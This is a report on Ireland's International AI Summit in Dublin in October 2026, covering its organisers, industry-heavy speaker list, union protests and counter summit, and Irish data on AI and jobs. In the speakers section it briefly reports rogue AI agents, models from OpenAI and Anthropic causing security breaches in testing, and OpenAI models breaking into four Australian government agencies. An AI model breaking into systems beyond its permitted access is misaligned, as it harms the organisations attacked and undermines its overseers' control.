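# Protests and press criticism of Ireland's International AI Summit, Dublin, October 2026

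## The summit: who held it, who came and what it was for

The International AI Summit was a one-day conference on artificial intelligence that the Irish government held in Dublin on 14 October 2026. European commissioners, Irish ministers and executives from many of the largest AI companies spoke to an invited audience about how Europe could use the technology to strengthen its economy. Trade unions, campaign groups, opposition politicians and journalists criticised the event, and delegates walked in past protesters and a picket of striking public servants. The critics disputed who was chosen to speak, what AI would do to jobs, how much electricity its data centres use, and whether Ireland could host the technology companies while helping to negotiate the rules that govern them. Most of these complaints depend on details of how the government set up the event.

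### The Council Presidency and the organiser

The summit was part of Ireland's Presidency of the Council of the European Union. The Council is where ministers from the 27 member states negotiate EU laws, most of which the European Parliament must also approve. Member states chair it in turn for six months each. Ireland's turn, its eighth since 1975 and first since 2013, runs from 1 July to 31 December 2026. The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment (2026), in *Ireland’s International AI Summit will officially launch European AI Innovation Month*, described the job as guiding negotiations and brokering agreement between member states. That autumn's negotiations included the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, so Ireland was chairing talks on rules for the companies in the same weeks that it hosted their executives.

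The Presidency does not oblige a country to hold a summit on AI, but Ireland had domestic reasons for choosing the subject. Niamh Smyth, the junior minister responsible for AI, called the event "a central commitment of mine" and a key deliverable of the national digital strategy. The Government of Ireland's *International AI Summit 2026*, the official notice of the event, also presents Ireland as the natural host, on the grounds that it is the main EU base for sixteen of the world's top twenty technology companies and eight leading developers of foundational AI models. Under EU data protection law, the location of a company's main establishment largely decides which national regulator leads its supervision. Much of the criticism starts from the same concentration of companies that the government presented as a qualification for hosting.

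The Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment, under its minister, Peter Burke, organised the summit in partnership with the European Commission, the EU's executive. The government allocated €341,000 to the summit from its Presidency budget and did not disclose what two other state agencies contributed.

The venue was the Royal Dublin Society (RDS), an old exhibition and conference centre in the suburb of Ballsbridge. Delegates could attend by invitation only, according to the department's event website, *International AI Summit*, although the Presidency's website offered the public a live stream. In March the department spoke of "over a thousand" guests. In June the department's *First look at speakers for International AI Summit 2026* projected 1,500, including chief executives, investors, heads of public bodies and journalists. Liz Carolan (2026) still gave 1,500 as the expected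 attendance five days before the event, in *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out*, an article for the nonprofit publication Tech Policy Press. She added that the government had not published the guest list.

### The theme and the programme

When RTÉ reported the announcement in March, in *Ireland to host International AI Summit in October*, the summit's theme was "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". By 13 April, when the department released *Harnessing AI* (2026), it had become "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". The department gave no reason for the change in that release. Officials were probably bringing the title into line with the rest of the Irish Presidency's programme, since Burke said in June that competitiveness was an important theme for the Presidency. But the word also has particular associations in Brussels. Carolan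 explains that the EU has been amending its regulations in the name of competitiveness, a process that it calls simplification and that critics of the Digital Omnibus call deregulation.

Under that title the department arranged three strands:

- "Applied AI and Sectoral Value Creation" dealt with uses of AI in particular industries and services, including healthcare, finance, manufacturing, agriculture and public administration.
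- "Infrastructure: Building Europe's AI Capacity" covered computing power, semiconductors, quantum technologies, digital connectivity and sustainable energy.
- "The AI Opportunity Ahead" looked at newer developments, among them agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks of many steps by themselves) and what the department called workforce transformation.

Collaboration, skills and "trustworthy AI governance as a competitiveness advantage" were to run through all three.

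Several of the subjects that critics raised appear in this outline, but in commercial terms. It lists energy as one of the foundations of AI leadership, regulation as something that could give European firms an edge, and work among the frontier technologies. The event's page on the website of the Irish Presidency of the Council of the European Union, *International AI Summit*, also promises discussion of a regulatory environment that would safeguard "citizens and values" as well as promote innovation. Even so, the organisers assumed that Europe should adopt more AI, and faster. There was no obvious session for debating whether to build another data centre, or whether to bring AI into a given workplace at all.

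Burke said in March that the summit would "attract further investment", and Smyth said in April that it would establish Ireland as "the go-to hub for the next generation of technology". On the eve of the event, the Anglo Celt's *International AI Summit in Dublin* (2026), a regional newspaper report, said Smyth also hoped that small and medium-sized Irish businesses would learn what AI could do for them. At the summit they could meet the large developers and hear about funding from Enterprise Ireland, the state agency that supports Irish companies. An exhibition floor served the same purpose. The department invited start-ups, smaller firms and multinationals to apply to exhibit, and the exhibits included robots, Meta's smart glasses and racks of quantum computing equipment.

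The summit also formally opened European AI Innovation Month, a series of events that the Commission and the Irish Presidency organised jointly to discuss and show off the development and use of AI in Europe. The series began at the RDS on 14 October and ended in Brussels on 17 November with the Commission's European Apply AI Summit, a conference on putting AI to use. The department described the series as four weeks long, though these dates span nearly five.

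### The speakers

Micheál Martin, the Taoiseach (Ireland's prime minister), opened the summit. Carolan (2026), reporting from the hall in *Riverdance Inside, Protestors Outside at Ireland’s Big AI Branding Bash*, noted that Martin slipped away as soon as the next speaker had finished, on a day when a public sector strike had closed the country's schools.

The next speaker, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, gave the opening address. She set out her vision of Europe as the "AI continent" and pointed to EU investments in computing infrastructure. On her way in, she had told reporters that competition was so intense that no company seemed to be putting enough time and resources into testing its models, according to *Presidente de Google DeepMind* (2026), an Agence France-Presse report carried by the Costa Rican news site CR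 Hoy. The Commission had gained new powers in August under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, and had sent all the major AI companies requests for information about their safety and security measures.

Brad Smith, vice chair and president of Microsoft, gave the morning's keynote speech after Smyth introduced him. The News International's *AI agent hacks are 'early warning shots'* (2026) reports that he called 2026 a "sobering year" because of rogue AI agents and argued for new safety laws. He said some companies had an allergy to regulation and needed to get over it. Microsoft's proposals began with "safety brakes", controls that would let users slow or shut off an AI system, especially one running critical infrastructure. Smith still wanted regulation to be balanced and mindful of innovation, so a listener could take the speech either as a concession to the industry's critics or as an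 early attempt to shape the law.

Demis Hassabis, co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also spoke about the security breaches that models from OpenAI and Anthropic had caused during testing that year. He called such episodes "early warning shots". He thought current systems were too limited to do major damage, but that serious incidents could follow within a year or two if companies and governments did not improve security. He suggested that developers should probably test new models first in isolated environments with no internet connection. Like Smith, he called for balance, saying that regulation had to be weighed against the opportunities, according to The Irish Times' *AI systems should adopt safety lessons from nuclear industry* (2026).

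Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer of OpenAI, was also on the programme. In her most widely reported comment, she told Bloomberg TV at the summit that businesses using cheap Chinese models were taking a cybersecurity risk. Anthropic's head of international had made a similar argument at the event a few hours earlier. *OpenAI's CFO says firms using Chinese AI models are risking security* (Constantin, 2026) reported Friar's warning alongside the fact that OpenAI's own models had broken into four Australian government agencies that year.

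These five were the best-known speakers. Company executives and business groups held 37 of the 45 speaking slots. Mairead McGuinness, a former European commissioner, chaired a discussion with executives from Siemens, Zalando and Ericsson, and asked them what kind of regulation Europe should pursue. The final agenda also listed two more commissioners, three Irish ministers and one trade unionist.

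Martin was the only head of government with a speaking slot, although the March announcement had promised "Heads of Government". On 9 October, the summary of Paul Hosford's Irish Examiner article *Dublin AI summit ‘will not be affected by industrial action’* (2026) still referred to "EU heads of state".

### Other AI summits with similar names

The Dublin summit was an event of the Council Presidency, run by an enterprise ministry, with a programme about Europe's economy. It is easily confused with the global AI summits, but it was not part of that series. The British government began the series at Bletchley Park in November 2023 with a meeting on the dangers of the most advanced AI systems, and further summits followed in Seoul in 2024, Paris in 2025 and New Delhi in 2026. At those diplomatic gatherings, government delegations tried to agree joint statements. Smyth had attended the New Delhi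 summit and referred to it when she announced Ireland's. The Irish government also launched a statement at its summit, the Dublin Declaration, which may have added to the confusion.

A second AI summit took place in Dublin a month later, on 13 November, when the leaders of the 27 EU member states met for what *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc’s first AI summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) described as their first summit devoted to AI. António Costa, the president of the European Council, which brings together the EU's heads of state and government, called the meeting. The outside speakers were Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of the French AI company Mistral, and Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who has become the most prominent person in the field to warn of its dangers. The day before, the European Political Community held a larger meeting on security, also in Dublin. *Europe’s AI Future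 and Security Challenges Take Center Stage at Dublin Summit* (Carolan, 2026) describes the Community as an informal forum that dates from 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The October protests and press criticism were not about either of these meetings.

### Timeline, March to November 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 March | The department announces the summit, with the theme "Enabling AI to Power European Growth". |
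| 13 April | The department publishes the new theme, "Harnessing AI to Revolutionise Europe's Competitiveness". |
| 4 June | The department names the first speakers and projects 1,500 delegates. |
| 1 July | Ireland takes over the Council Presidency. |
| 17 July | RTÉ reports that trade unions are seeking an invitation to the summit. |
| 9 October | Tech Policy Press publishes its analysis of the agenda. The Irish Examiner reports that industrial action will not affect the summit. |
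| 10–11 October | The technology branch of the Communications Workers' Union holds its Workers' AI Counter Summit in Dublin. |
| 14 October | The International AI Summit takes place at the RDS, with protesters and striking public servants outside. European AI Innovation Month begins. |
| 7 November | Date of the campaigners' march over data centres. |

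## Who was given a place on the stage

Companies and business groups held 37 of the 45 speaking slots at the summit, or 82%. Liz Carolan reported this in Tech Policy Press on 9 October, based on the official agenda. The other eight slots went to Irish ministers, European commissioners and one trade unionist. Carolan found no academics or representatives of civil society organisations on the agenda.

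Her main example was the panel "AI Transforming Health: From Discovery to Patient Care". Three of the four speakers came from the pharmaceutical companies Johnson & Johnson, Novartis and Sanofi. The fourth came from Nuritas, an Irish firm that uses AI to discover peptides, short chains of amino acids that can affect health. The speakers could discuss discovery with authority, but on patient care the panel had nobody to represent the patients who would use these products or the public health authorities that would pay for them.

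In September, the still incomplete speaker list on the department's event website had 22 company executives and two commissioners, with Martin, Burke and Smyth named separately as the hosts. Company executives therefore made up 22 of the 27 people, or 81%, almost the same share as Carolan found in the full agenda a month later.

| | Event website, September (people) | Agenda, 9 October (slots) |
|---|---|---|
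| Companies and business groups | 22 | 37 |
| European commissioners | 2 | 3 |
| Taoiseach and Irish ministers | 3 | 4 |
| Trade unions | 0 | 1 |
| Civil society organisations | 0 | 0 |
| Academics | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 45 |

### What the count leaves out

Slots varied in length. Brad Smith's keynote for Microsoft and the trade unionist's share of a ten-minute session each count as one. Counting minutes instead could raise or lower the companies' share, since Martin and Virkkunen also had prominent places at the start of the day. The count also seems to leave out people who chaired sessions. The former commissioner Mairead McGuinness, for example, fits none of Carolan's categories.

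The companies also had different interests. Of the 22 executives on the September list, nine worked for American technology companies such as Intel, Salesforce and OpenAI. Others came from the airline Ryanair and the food company Kerry Group, which presumably buy far more AI than they sell. The list also included small Irish firms such as Equal1, which builds quantum computers. A start-up and a multinational may well want different rules, but all the executives would have been speaking as employers about how AI should enter a workplace.

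The biggest American developers were well represented. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had prominent slots, and the panels included Meta, Nvidia, Amazon and Anthropic, as well as European-founded firms such as Mistral and SAP. The White House had recently announced a voluntary safety accord with six American AI and chip companies. According to Carolan, five of the six were due on stage in Dublin.

Protesters outside the RDS complained that the summit lacked independent or critical voices. Smith and Hassabis discussed the dangers of AI on stage, but both work for companies that sell the systems they were warning about. No academics or campaigners had a slot, though they could have said whether the remedies the two men proposed were adequate.

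### The human rights commission's letters

Six months before the event, the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) had asked the department for a wider range of speakers. The IHREC is a state body that serves as Ireland's national human rights institution and equality body. Under the EU's AI Act, it is also one of the authorities that can request documents about high-risk AI systems to protect fundamental rights.

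On 17 April, four days after the department published the summit's final theme, the commission's director, Deirdre Malone, wrote to its senior official for digital and EU affairs. In IHREC's *Letter to the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment* (2026), she welcomed the summit and made no complaint about companies. She argued that innovation and competitiveness must not come at the expense of fundamental rights, and that it was "critical" for human rights and equality experts to appear as speakers and panellists. Much of her case rested on the government's new digital strategy, which had repeatedly promised to protect citizens' rights. She said the summit was a chance to show that commitment in practice, and offered to suggest speakers.

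Two months later, Malone had received no reply. In her second letter, *Human rights and Equality Considerations in the International AI Summit 2026 Programme* (2026), she wrote that, as she understood it, the department had not engaged with anyone else on the subject either. By then the department had announced its first speakers and launched the event website. Malone welcomed the references to trustworthy AI but found no sign of any discussion of fundamental rights.

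Given these letters, the gap in the programme is hard to explain as an oversight. The department received a specific request in April, with an offer of names, when it had yet to announce almost all of its speakers. It may have answered Malone later in the summer, but the commission did not get a slot on the October agenda. The closest thing to a rights speaker was probably Michael McGrath, Ireland's European Commissioner, whose responsibilities include justice and consumer protection.

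### How a trade unionist joined the programme

On 16 July the Financial Services Union (2026), which represents bank staff, publicly called on Smyth to invite trade unions to "participate fully" in the summit. Its general secretary, John O'Connell, was responding to her description of panels on the future of AI in the workplace. According to him, she had said people from government, industry and research would take part. He thought the employees whose jobs were under threat should be at the centre of any decisions about AI.

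O'Connell also had experience that would have been useful on a panel about AI and work. His union had negotiated an agreement with Bank of Ireland on managing the effects of AI at work, and it belonged to a European forum in which unions and banks had agreed on a set of principles for the technology. It had also produced research on AI in the workplace with TASC, an Irish think tank.

The CWU was less interested in an invitation. When it announced its own Counter Summit, its deputy general secretary, Ian McArdle, told Irish Tech News that members believed "token representation would be insufficient" (*Workers Against Slopaganda, Workers' AI Counter-Summit*). The union's general secretary, Seán McDonagh, said a real seat at the table meant collective bargaining, the right of workers to negotiate as a group with their employer.

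The July complaint had no visible effect for weeks. On 4 September a circular to members, CWU's *GSG 26-26 Workers’ AI Counter Summit* (2026), still said the government's event had no worker representatives. By 9 October the agenda included a session called "The Changing World of Work", in which a CWU speaker would share ten minutes with Technology Ireland, an employers' group, giving organised labour five minutes of the day if they split the time equally.

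Carolan gave two accounts of how this came about. On 9 October she wrote that the unions had criticised the summit in July and that the organisers "subsequently" added the CWU. Five days later she reported that the change had followed a committee hearing, a few weeks earlier, at which Oireachtas members challenged the minister in charge about the lack of worker representation.

The two accounts are compatible, because the first gives only an order of events, but the second fits the dates better. The place for a worker representative went to the CWU, so if the July complaint had been enough by itself, the CWU would probably have known about the place before early September. More likely, the unions raised the issue and pressure from parliament then persuaded the department to act.

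The Financial Services Union also lobbied in private. On the eve of the summit, its *FSU will attend the EU AI Conference after securing union participation* (2026) announced that the union would attend as a delegate. It said the union had strongly criticised the lack of union involvement "last month", which would be September, and had then lobbied the government and met Smyth. The headline implies that this worked, and the lobbying may have helped the CWU as well. The Financial Services Union itself got a seat in the audience. O'Connell was still annoyed, saying that unions "should not have to lobby Government" for an invitation to such events.

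The organisers could have anticipated the complaint, because unions and other groups had made the same one about the British government's summit at Bletchley Park. They signed an open letter to the prime minister in October 2023, just before that summit. According to *Global Summit on AI Safety* (2023), a statement by the British shop workers' union Usdaw, the signatories called the event a missed opportunity and said it had marginalised the workers and communities that AI would affect most.

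### The department's reasons

Documents from the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment suggest why the list of speakers looked as it did. In the department's March announcement, Smyth said the government was preparing the summit "in lockstep with the European Commission and our industry partners". A month later, officials described the plans to a group that advises them on digital business. The department's record of that meeting, *Enterprise Digital Advisory Forum* (2026), gives the focus as applied AI and the move "from research excellence to real-world AI deployment". It also lists IDA Ireland, the state agency that attracts foreign companies to the country, among the bodies working closely with Smyth and her officials.

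This reasoning helps explain the choice of speakers. If the subject was how firms use AI, the people who run firms were the obvious experts, and an academic might have seemed to belong to the phase Europe was supposed to be leaving behind. Smyth also used the speakers to promote Ireland. When the department announced the first of them in June, she said their participation reflected the country's growing status as a hub for AI "innovation, investment, and policy leadership".

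Some politicians had wanted this emphasis for a while. In an April 2025 debate, a TD who had worked in the technology sector called AI one of the biggest economic opportunities of the generation (Oireachtas, 2025). The TD asked the Taoiseach to treat AI as more than a technology issue and make it "a cornerstone of Ireland's future economic strategy".

This is a good defence of a trade conference, but it works less well for the summit, because the same announcements described a political purpose for it. In March Smyth called it an opportunity "to shape the European agenda on AI at the highest level". In June the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment said the summit would examine how AI could transform Europe's society as well as its economy, and would set out a path to "human-centric and trustworthy AI". Patients, employees and rights bodies have as much standing on those questions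 as chief executives. The questions also mattered more than usual that autumn, because Ireland was chairing the talks on the Digital Omnibus.

Burke had himself seen the value of a broader mix at the AI summit in Paris. Answering a parliamentary question about that summit in February 2025, he mentioned civil society groups among those with whom to discuss how different parts of the world were approaching AI, RTÉ reported. He also said that the government fully supported "guardrails" for AI in the European Union.

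On the day of the Dublin summit, Martin announced a new forum on the effects of AI in the workplace and urged critics of the technology to focus on its positives, according to The Irish Times' *AI will not bring about ‘displacement’ in public service, says Taoiseach* (2026). He offered critics this forum rather than a place on the stage. A standing forum could be more useful to the unions than a five-minute speech at the RDS, depending on who sits on it and whether ministers act on its advice.

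### The guests and the events nearby

The audience may have been more varied than the list of speakers. In its official notice, the government had promised a gathering of political leaders, chief executives, investors, innovators and academics. No academics were on the agenda, though some may have been among the guests. Their absence from the agenda is harder to reconcile with Smyth's remark, as reported by O'Connell, that people from research would be on the panels. Hassabis, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry, is a researcher, but he was there as the head of a Google laboratory.

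The department expected about 1,500 people, but there is no published guest list, so outsiders can identify only a few of them. The department invited ministers from other EU countries. An online archive of Estonian government documents contains its letter of July 2026, addressed to "Dear Minister" and filed by Estonia's economy ministry. The Financial Services Union had a place as a delegate. Carolan saw Irish and EU officials, technology executives and a "select handful" of journalists inside the hall, and described the audience as mostly middle-aged policy professionals.

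Companies filled the programme, but if she was right about the audience, they did not fill the room. That would answer one complaint but strengthen another, because officials are the audience that a company with views on regulation would most like to address, and the public cannot check which officials attended or whom they met between sessions. Anyone could watch the speeches on the live stream, but not the conversations over coffee, which are the main reason many delegates go to a conference.

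People who wanted a different discussion had to find it outside the summit. The Centre for Digital Ethics organised what it called a "complementary public-interest conversation" alongside the event. It was to cover the "human values, institutions and ways of life" that technological progress ought to serve, not just what AI can do or how quickly organisations can deploy it. The word "complementary" suggests that the centre wanted to supply what the official programme lacked without opposing the summit. The CWU's technology branch openly opposed the summit, and its Counter Summit the weekend before gave a platform to campaign groups including Oxfam and the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19.

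## The Workers' AI Counter Summit and the dispute over jobs

The Workers' AI Counter Summit took place on Saturday 10 and Sunday 11 October 2026 at the headquarters of the Communications Workers' Union on Dublin's North Circular Road. The union's branch for technology workers, the Digital and Techworker Alliance (DATA), organised the event to put workers at the centre of a debate that it thought politicians and companies were having without them.

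The slogan was "Workers Against Slopaganda", which joins "propaganda" to "slop", slang for low-quality material made with AI. On the event's web page, DATA's *AI Counter Summit* (2026), the organisers said this was "not a blanket rejection of technology". They objected to companies developing and deploying AI simply for profit, whatever it did to workers and communities, but they also wanted room for the "refusal of tech products that oppose our social interests". The CWU's circular to members was milder, saying the purpose was "not to oppose technology and its integration into the workplace". Members who read only the circular would have expected a discussion of how to bring AI into work, whereas DATA's page also left open whether to bring it in at all.

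Both documents give the wrong date for the government's summit, 16 October, which is two days too late. The branch also expected academic institutions to take part in the summit, but no academic had a speaking slot at the RDS.

The organisers invited the public to propose talks, workshops, music, poetry and film for the programme, and extended the deadline from 1 to 15 September. They also published questions for the weekend, including whether AI is a tool or a product, who decides how it enters a workplace, and what democratic governance of it would look like.

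### The programme and what took place

The best-known guest was Paris Marx, a technology writer who presents the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*. Marx was due to talk about *Hyperscale*, a forthcoming book on big technology companies' data centres. Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist who directs the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, was to speak about data workers, whose labour underpins AI systems. Sonia Fereidooni, a doctoral student at Cambridge, was to describe the drive to unionise Google DeepMind, whose chairman would appear at the government's summit the following Wednesday. Fereidooni belongs to United Tech and Allied Workers, a British union, and to No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by technology workers against their employers' contracts with Israel.

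The organisers also put these three on a panel called "Organising Against the AI Hype" with Layla Wade of the Balanced Economy Project, which campaigns against monopolies. A separate panel for civil society organisations was to discuss fundamental rights and "people's voices" in the governance of AI. Misa Norigami was to represent SOMO, a Dutch research group that investigates multinational companies, and has recently been studying data centres. ARTICLE 19, Oxfam and 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights organisation, were also due to take part.

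All of this comes from the advance programme, and press reports confirm some of it. Marx did attend, and appears in the photograph with The Irish Times' *Employers use AI to monitor staff* (2026). According to that article, attendees heard that employers were using AI to watch their staff, that the staff were not benefiting from the technology, and that some sectors, such as the legal profession, were moving to "completely eliminate" many entry-level roles. A week later the American public radio network NPR broadcast a report on the event, *In Dublin, tech workers raise concerns about AI* (Rubin, 2026), which described a group of workers who had met to discuss their concerns about AI in Irish workplaces and in Irish life. Many of the companies that employ Dublin's technology workers are American, which probably explains NPR's interest.

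### Four complaints about AI at work

Staff of Covalen, an outsourcing company that works for Meta, had already protested over AI and their jobs in May, outside Leinster House, the seat of the Irish parliament. In an opinion article for the Irish Examiner, *Irish tech workers at Meta and Covalen can turn to unions*, Golden presented the dispute as a fight against replacement by AI. He argued that unions could help workers again, as they had through industrialisation and earlier waves of automation.

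Opposition politicians made a similar case about Meta itself. Sinéad Gibney, a TD who speaks on enterprise for the Social Democrats, said Meta had told the government that it planned to lay off 20% of its employees. She said it had 1,800 staff in Ireland, 40% fewer than three years before, which implies it had about 3,000 then. Her figures do not separate jobs lost to AI from jobs that Meta would have cut anyway.

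A separate complaint, about monitoring, concerns workers who keep their jobs. Employers can use AI to assign shifts, measure output and flag slow workers, and workers may not know how the system produced its results. SIPTU, one of Ireland's largest unions, debated such uses in the same week as the Counter Summit. On 8 October, delegates from its transport, energy, aviation and construction division unanimously passed a motion on AI in aviation, covering rostering, performance monitoring, maintenance and security screening. The motion called for an assessment of the effects on the workforce before major automation projects, according to the Westmeath Independent's *SIPTU calls for worker safeguards on AI at Athlone conference* (2026). The division's organiser, Willie Noone, accepted that AI could make aviation safer and more efficient, but wanted human judgment to stay central wherever safety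 was at stake.

Noone also called for mandatory consultation with unions, industry-funded training, and retraining or redeployment instead of compulsory redundancy. The unions agreed most closely on the demand for a say in how employers introduce AI. The day before the government's summit, the Financial Services Union said the integration of AI "cannot be left to the employer" and should come through collective bargaining. This goes further than consultation, which would oblige an employer only to listen. In collective bargaining, the two sides negotiate terms, though they may still fail to agree.

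The unions' best evidence on this point came from the Health Service Executive (HSE), the state body that runs the public health service, which had published a strategy for using AI in care. Kevin Callinan, general secretary of Fórsa, a union that mainly represents public servants, told a conference that 30 organisations had contributed to the strategy and that none of them represented workers (*Workers as well as employers need to feel AI benefit*, The Irish Times, 2026). Edward Mathews, acting chair of the health service unions' joint panel, had also said in a statement published by SIPTU that the HSE had "ploughed ahead" without properly consulting workers.

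The Department of Health replied that it acknowledged the concerns about "staff engagement, training, and human oversight" and welcomed the HSE's dialogue with the unions, RTÉ reported. The reply did not dispute the complaint. Fórsa had already sought an urgent meeting with the HSE's chief technology officer. Its executive had also put a motion to the union's conference in Killarney calling for AI clauses in the next public service pay agreement, Shanahan told members in *Conference Opens*. Such clauses would let a union enforce what had been a general demand for a voice.

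The fourth complaint, the subject of Birhane's talk, concerned the conditions of data workers. Developers need people to label images and text, rate models' answers and remove disturbing material. Many of these people work for contractors, so a company can present a product as automatic while a large workforce remains out of sight. DATA argued that those who build and maintain the technology have "vital expertise" about its effects on work and society. Companies at the government's summit could not make this complaint for the workers, because contractors' low costs help make the systems affordable to develop. AI creates jobs of this kind as well as removing others, and the dispute over data work is about pay, security and exposure to harmful content.

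### The government's replies

Micheál Martin answered part of this at the summit on 14 October, saying AI would not bring about "displacement" in the public service. He also announced the workplace forum and asked critics to look at the positives. The Irish Times reported him as saying that Ireland needed to embrace the possibilities of AI without "compromising on our core values".

The pledge on public service jobs was the firmest of these replies and the one a government is most able to keep, because the state is the employer. But Martin did not extend it to the private sector, where DATA's members work. The word "displacement" is also somewhat ambiguous. A department that stops replacing retirees can shrink for years without displacing anyone, and a clerk who moves to a different post still has a job. The unions would need to know whether the pledge covers the number of posts or only the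 people who hold them now.

His junior minister, Niamh Smyth, had been less reassuring. In an interview published on 9 October, she called herself "cautiously optimistic" but said that AI would affect people because in various areas "it won't take as many humans". She was speaking about the labour market more widely, according to The Irish Times' *‘AI Minister’ Niamh Smyth* (2026), so the two statements can both be true. The Department of Finance had also acknowledged the danger the unions were raising. Alongside that week's budget, it drew attention to "risks to employment prospects from AI over the medium-term", according to The Irish Times' *Will AI kill our rosy jobs growth forecasts?* (2026).

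The workplace forum is separate from the Cabinet committee on AI that Martin proposed the day before the summit. He was to chair that committee, which would cover the regulation and impact of the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Taoiseach to chair new Cabinet AI committee on regulation and impact* (2026). Ministers settle policy among themselves in Cabinet committees, so a union cannot expect to bargain there.

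By November, ministers were considering changes to the public service that went well beyond giving staff new software. A paper for a Cabinet committee argued that AI should prompt a rethink of how the government operates, with better services and shorter waiting times. The Irish Times' *AI should be catalyst to rethink how Government operates, Ministers told* (2026) reported the paper a month after Martin's speech. Reform on that scale would test his pledge, since redesigning services would almost certainly change some of the jobs in them.

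### Disagreements among the unions

Callinan said Fórsa was not "in outright opposition to" AI, but wanted to make sure that workers would benefit from its use. This position is close to the CWU's own circular and further from the DATA branch's talk of refusing products, although neither Fórsa nor the branch wanted a general ban. Their members' circumstances may explain some of the difference. Many Fórsa members work for the state, which had just promised them no displacement. DATA organises people in private companies, some of which were cutting staff while investing in AI.

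Owen Reidy, general secretary of the Irish Congress of Trade Unions, the umbrella body for most unions in the country, was due to argue before politicians for a central role for workers as workplaces changed. But the Congress also planned to warn that "catastrophising" over the risk of job losses "will undermine attempts to improve job quality", according to The Irish Times' *Union boss set to warn politicians on hazard of mishandling artificial intelligence* (2026).

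One practical argument for this position is that workers who believe their jobs will disappear whatever they do have little reason to negotiate over surveillance or training, and an employer can use the same belief to persuade them to accept worse conditions. But a union that plays down job losses risks being late to bargain over redundancy terms. Golden's article and the Covalen protest were based on the opposite judgment, that the threat of replacement would bring workers into unions.

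Despite these disagreements, the unions wanted much the same thing from employers. They differed over how alarmed to sound and whether to attend the government's summit, oppose it or do both. The CWU did both, with a speaker at the RDS three days after its own event closed.

### Irish evidence on AI and employment

In the Working in Ireland Survey, about a third of workers in Ireland said they used AI in their jobs, and almost half of those, or roughly one worker in six, used it every day (The Irish Times, *Engagement with AI at work growing, survey finds*, 2026). The effects on employment could therefore still grow a good deal.

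In February, the Department of Finance (2026) published the most detailed Irish study so far of AI's effects on employment. The department concluded that AI "may be beginning to influence" employment patterns, especially among younger workers and in highly digitised sectors. Its economists sorted jobs by their exposure to AI and compared their employment growth between 2023 and 2025.

Slides from the Department of Finance (2026) describe the two indexes behind this work. The first scores each occupation's exposure, which is roughly how much the abilities it requires overlap with what AI can do. The second adjusts that score for complementarity, the likelihood that AI will help a person do the job instead of doing it for them. A surgeon and a telephone clerk might both have tasks that AI can perform, but the surgeon is harder to replace. On the department's measure, 63% of employment in Ireland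 is "relatively exposed", compared with an average of 60% in advanced economies.

| Group of workers | Change in employment, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|
| Sectors at low risk from AI | up 6.25% |
| Sectors at medium risk | up 4.5% |
| Sectors at high risk | up about 4% |
| Aged 15–29, high-risk sectors | down 1% |
| Aged 15–29, technology sector | down about 20% |
| Aged 30–59, technology sector | up 12% |

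The first three rows, which Reuters reported, give only weak support to fears of mass job losses. Employment grew everywhere, and only slightly more slowly in high-risk sectors than in medium-risk ones. The split by age is more striking. Fortune (2026) reported that employment in technology had fallen by a fifth among young people while rising among their older colleagues. The department's comparison group makes it less likely that this was just a bad period for young workers generally, because less exposed sectors showed no similar gap, and in some low-risk categories employment grew faster among the young, according to Gizmodo.

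AI is not the only possible cause. Technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back, and companies trying to save money often stop recruiting graduates before they dismiss experienced staff. That would produce the same split by age in the same sector. The department said only that its findings were "consistent with international evidence" that AI mostly affects junior employees in highly digitalised sectors. Comparing young people in similar technology jobs at firms that had and had not adopted AI would provide better evidence of the cause.

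Hiring figures provided similar evidence. On the day of the summit, The Irish Times' *Entry-level hiring in AI-augmented sectors drops by 16%* (2026) reported the latest Labour Market Pulse, a survey associated with IDA Ireland, the agency that had helped to prepare the event. "Augmented" usually describes work in which AI assists people, so the fall was in sectors where optimists would expect workers to be relatively safe. Even if every employer adopted Martin's pledge, it would not cover graduates who are never hired, because they have not been displaced from a job.

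Later evidence makes the focus on young people less certain. *Public and private sector action required to deal with AI impact* (The Irish Times, 1 December 2026) reported that a conference on the future of work heard that the data suggested AI had hit young and mature workers about equally. Barbara Gerstenberger of Eurofound, the EU agency that studies living and working conditions, said hiring patterns had changed in the sectors that had incorporated AI most effectively. The two accounts may measure different things, since the department compared employment by age within Ireland, while Eurofound's research covers the whole EU.

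Estimates of future losses depend more heavily on assumptions. *AI & income inequality in Ireland* (Doorley, O'Connor and colleagues, 2026), a study by Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute (ESRI), took international estimates of how AI might change employment, wages and returns on capital, and applied them to current jobs in Ireland. It then used SWITCH, the institute's model of the Irish tax and welfare system, to calculate the effect on household incomes. In the central scenario, 7% of current jobs could be lost in the short to medium term, The Journal reported. The losses would fall mainly on highly educated workers, and average disposable income would drop.

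That result comes from a simulation, and ESRI's *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality* acknowledges that it leaves out any new jobs AI might create. The 7% is therefore closer to an estimate of gross losses than a forecast of unemployment. It is also far below two other figures in the Irish debate, the department's 63% and an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI could affect more than 40% of jobs. Those figures count jobs that AI may change, including some it may improve, so neither is a prediction of redundancies.

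A skills report covered in The Irish Times' *Ireland creating AI jobs at up to three times pace* (2026) provides some evidence on the jobs that the ESRI left out. It found that Ireland was creating AI jobs at up to three times the pace of neighbouring countries. It also identified a risk of a two-speed economy, because large companies were adopting AI much faster than small ones. Fast growth can still mean a modest number of jobs, and specialist posts at multinationals do little for junior solicitors or content moderators who need work.

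Employers expected less disruption than the ESRI's scenario implies. The Irish Times' *HR bosses predict AI will not cause ‘significant reduction’ in employee numbers* (2026) reported a week after the summit that human resources managers predicted no "significant reduction" in employee numbers, and that a quarter of them expected AI to have minimal impact on workplace structures. These managers know their companies' plans, but they also have reasons not to announce cuts in a survey.

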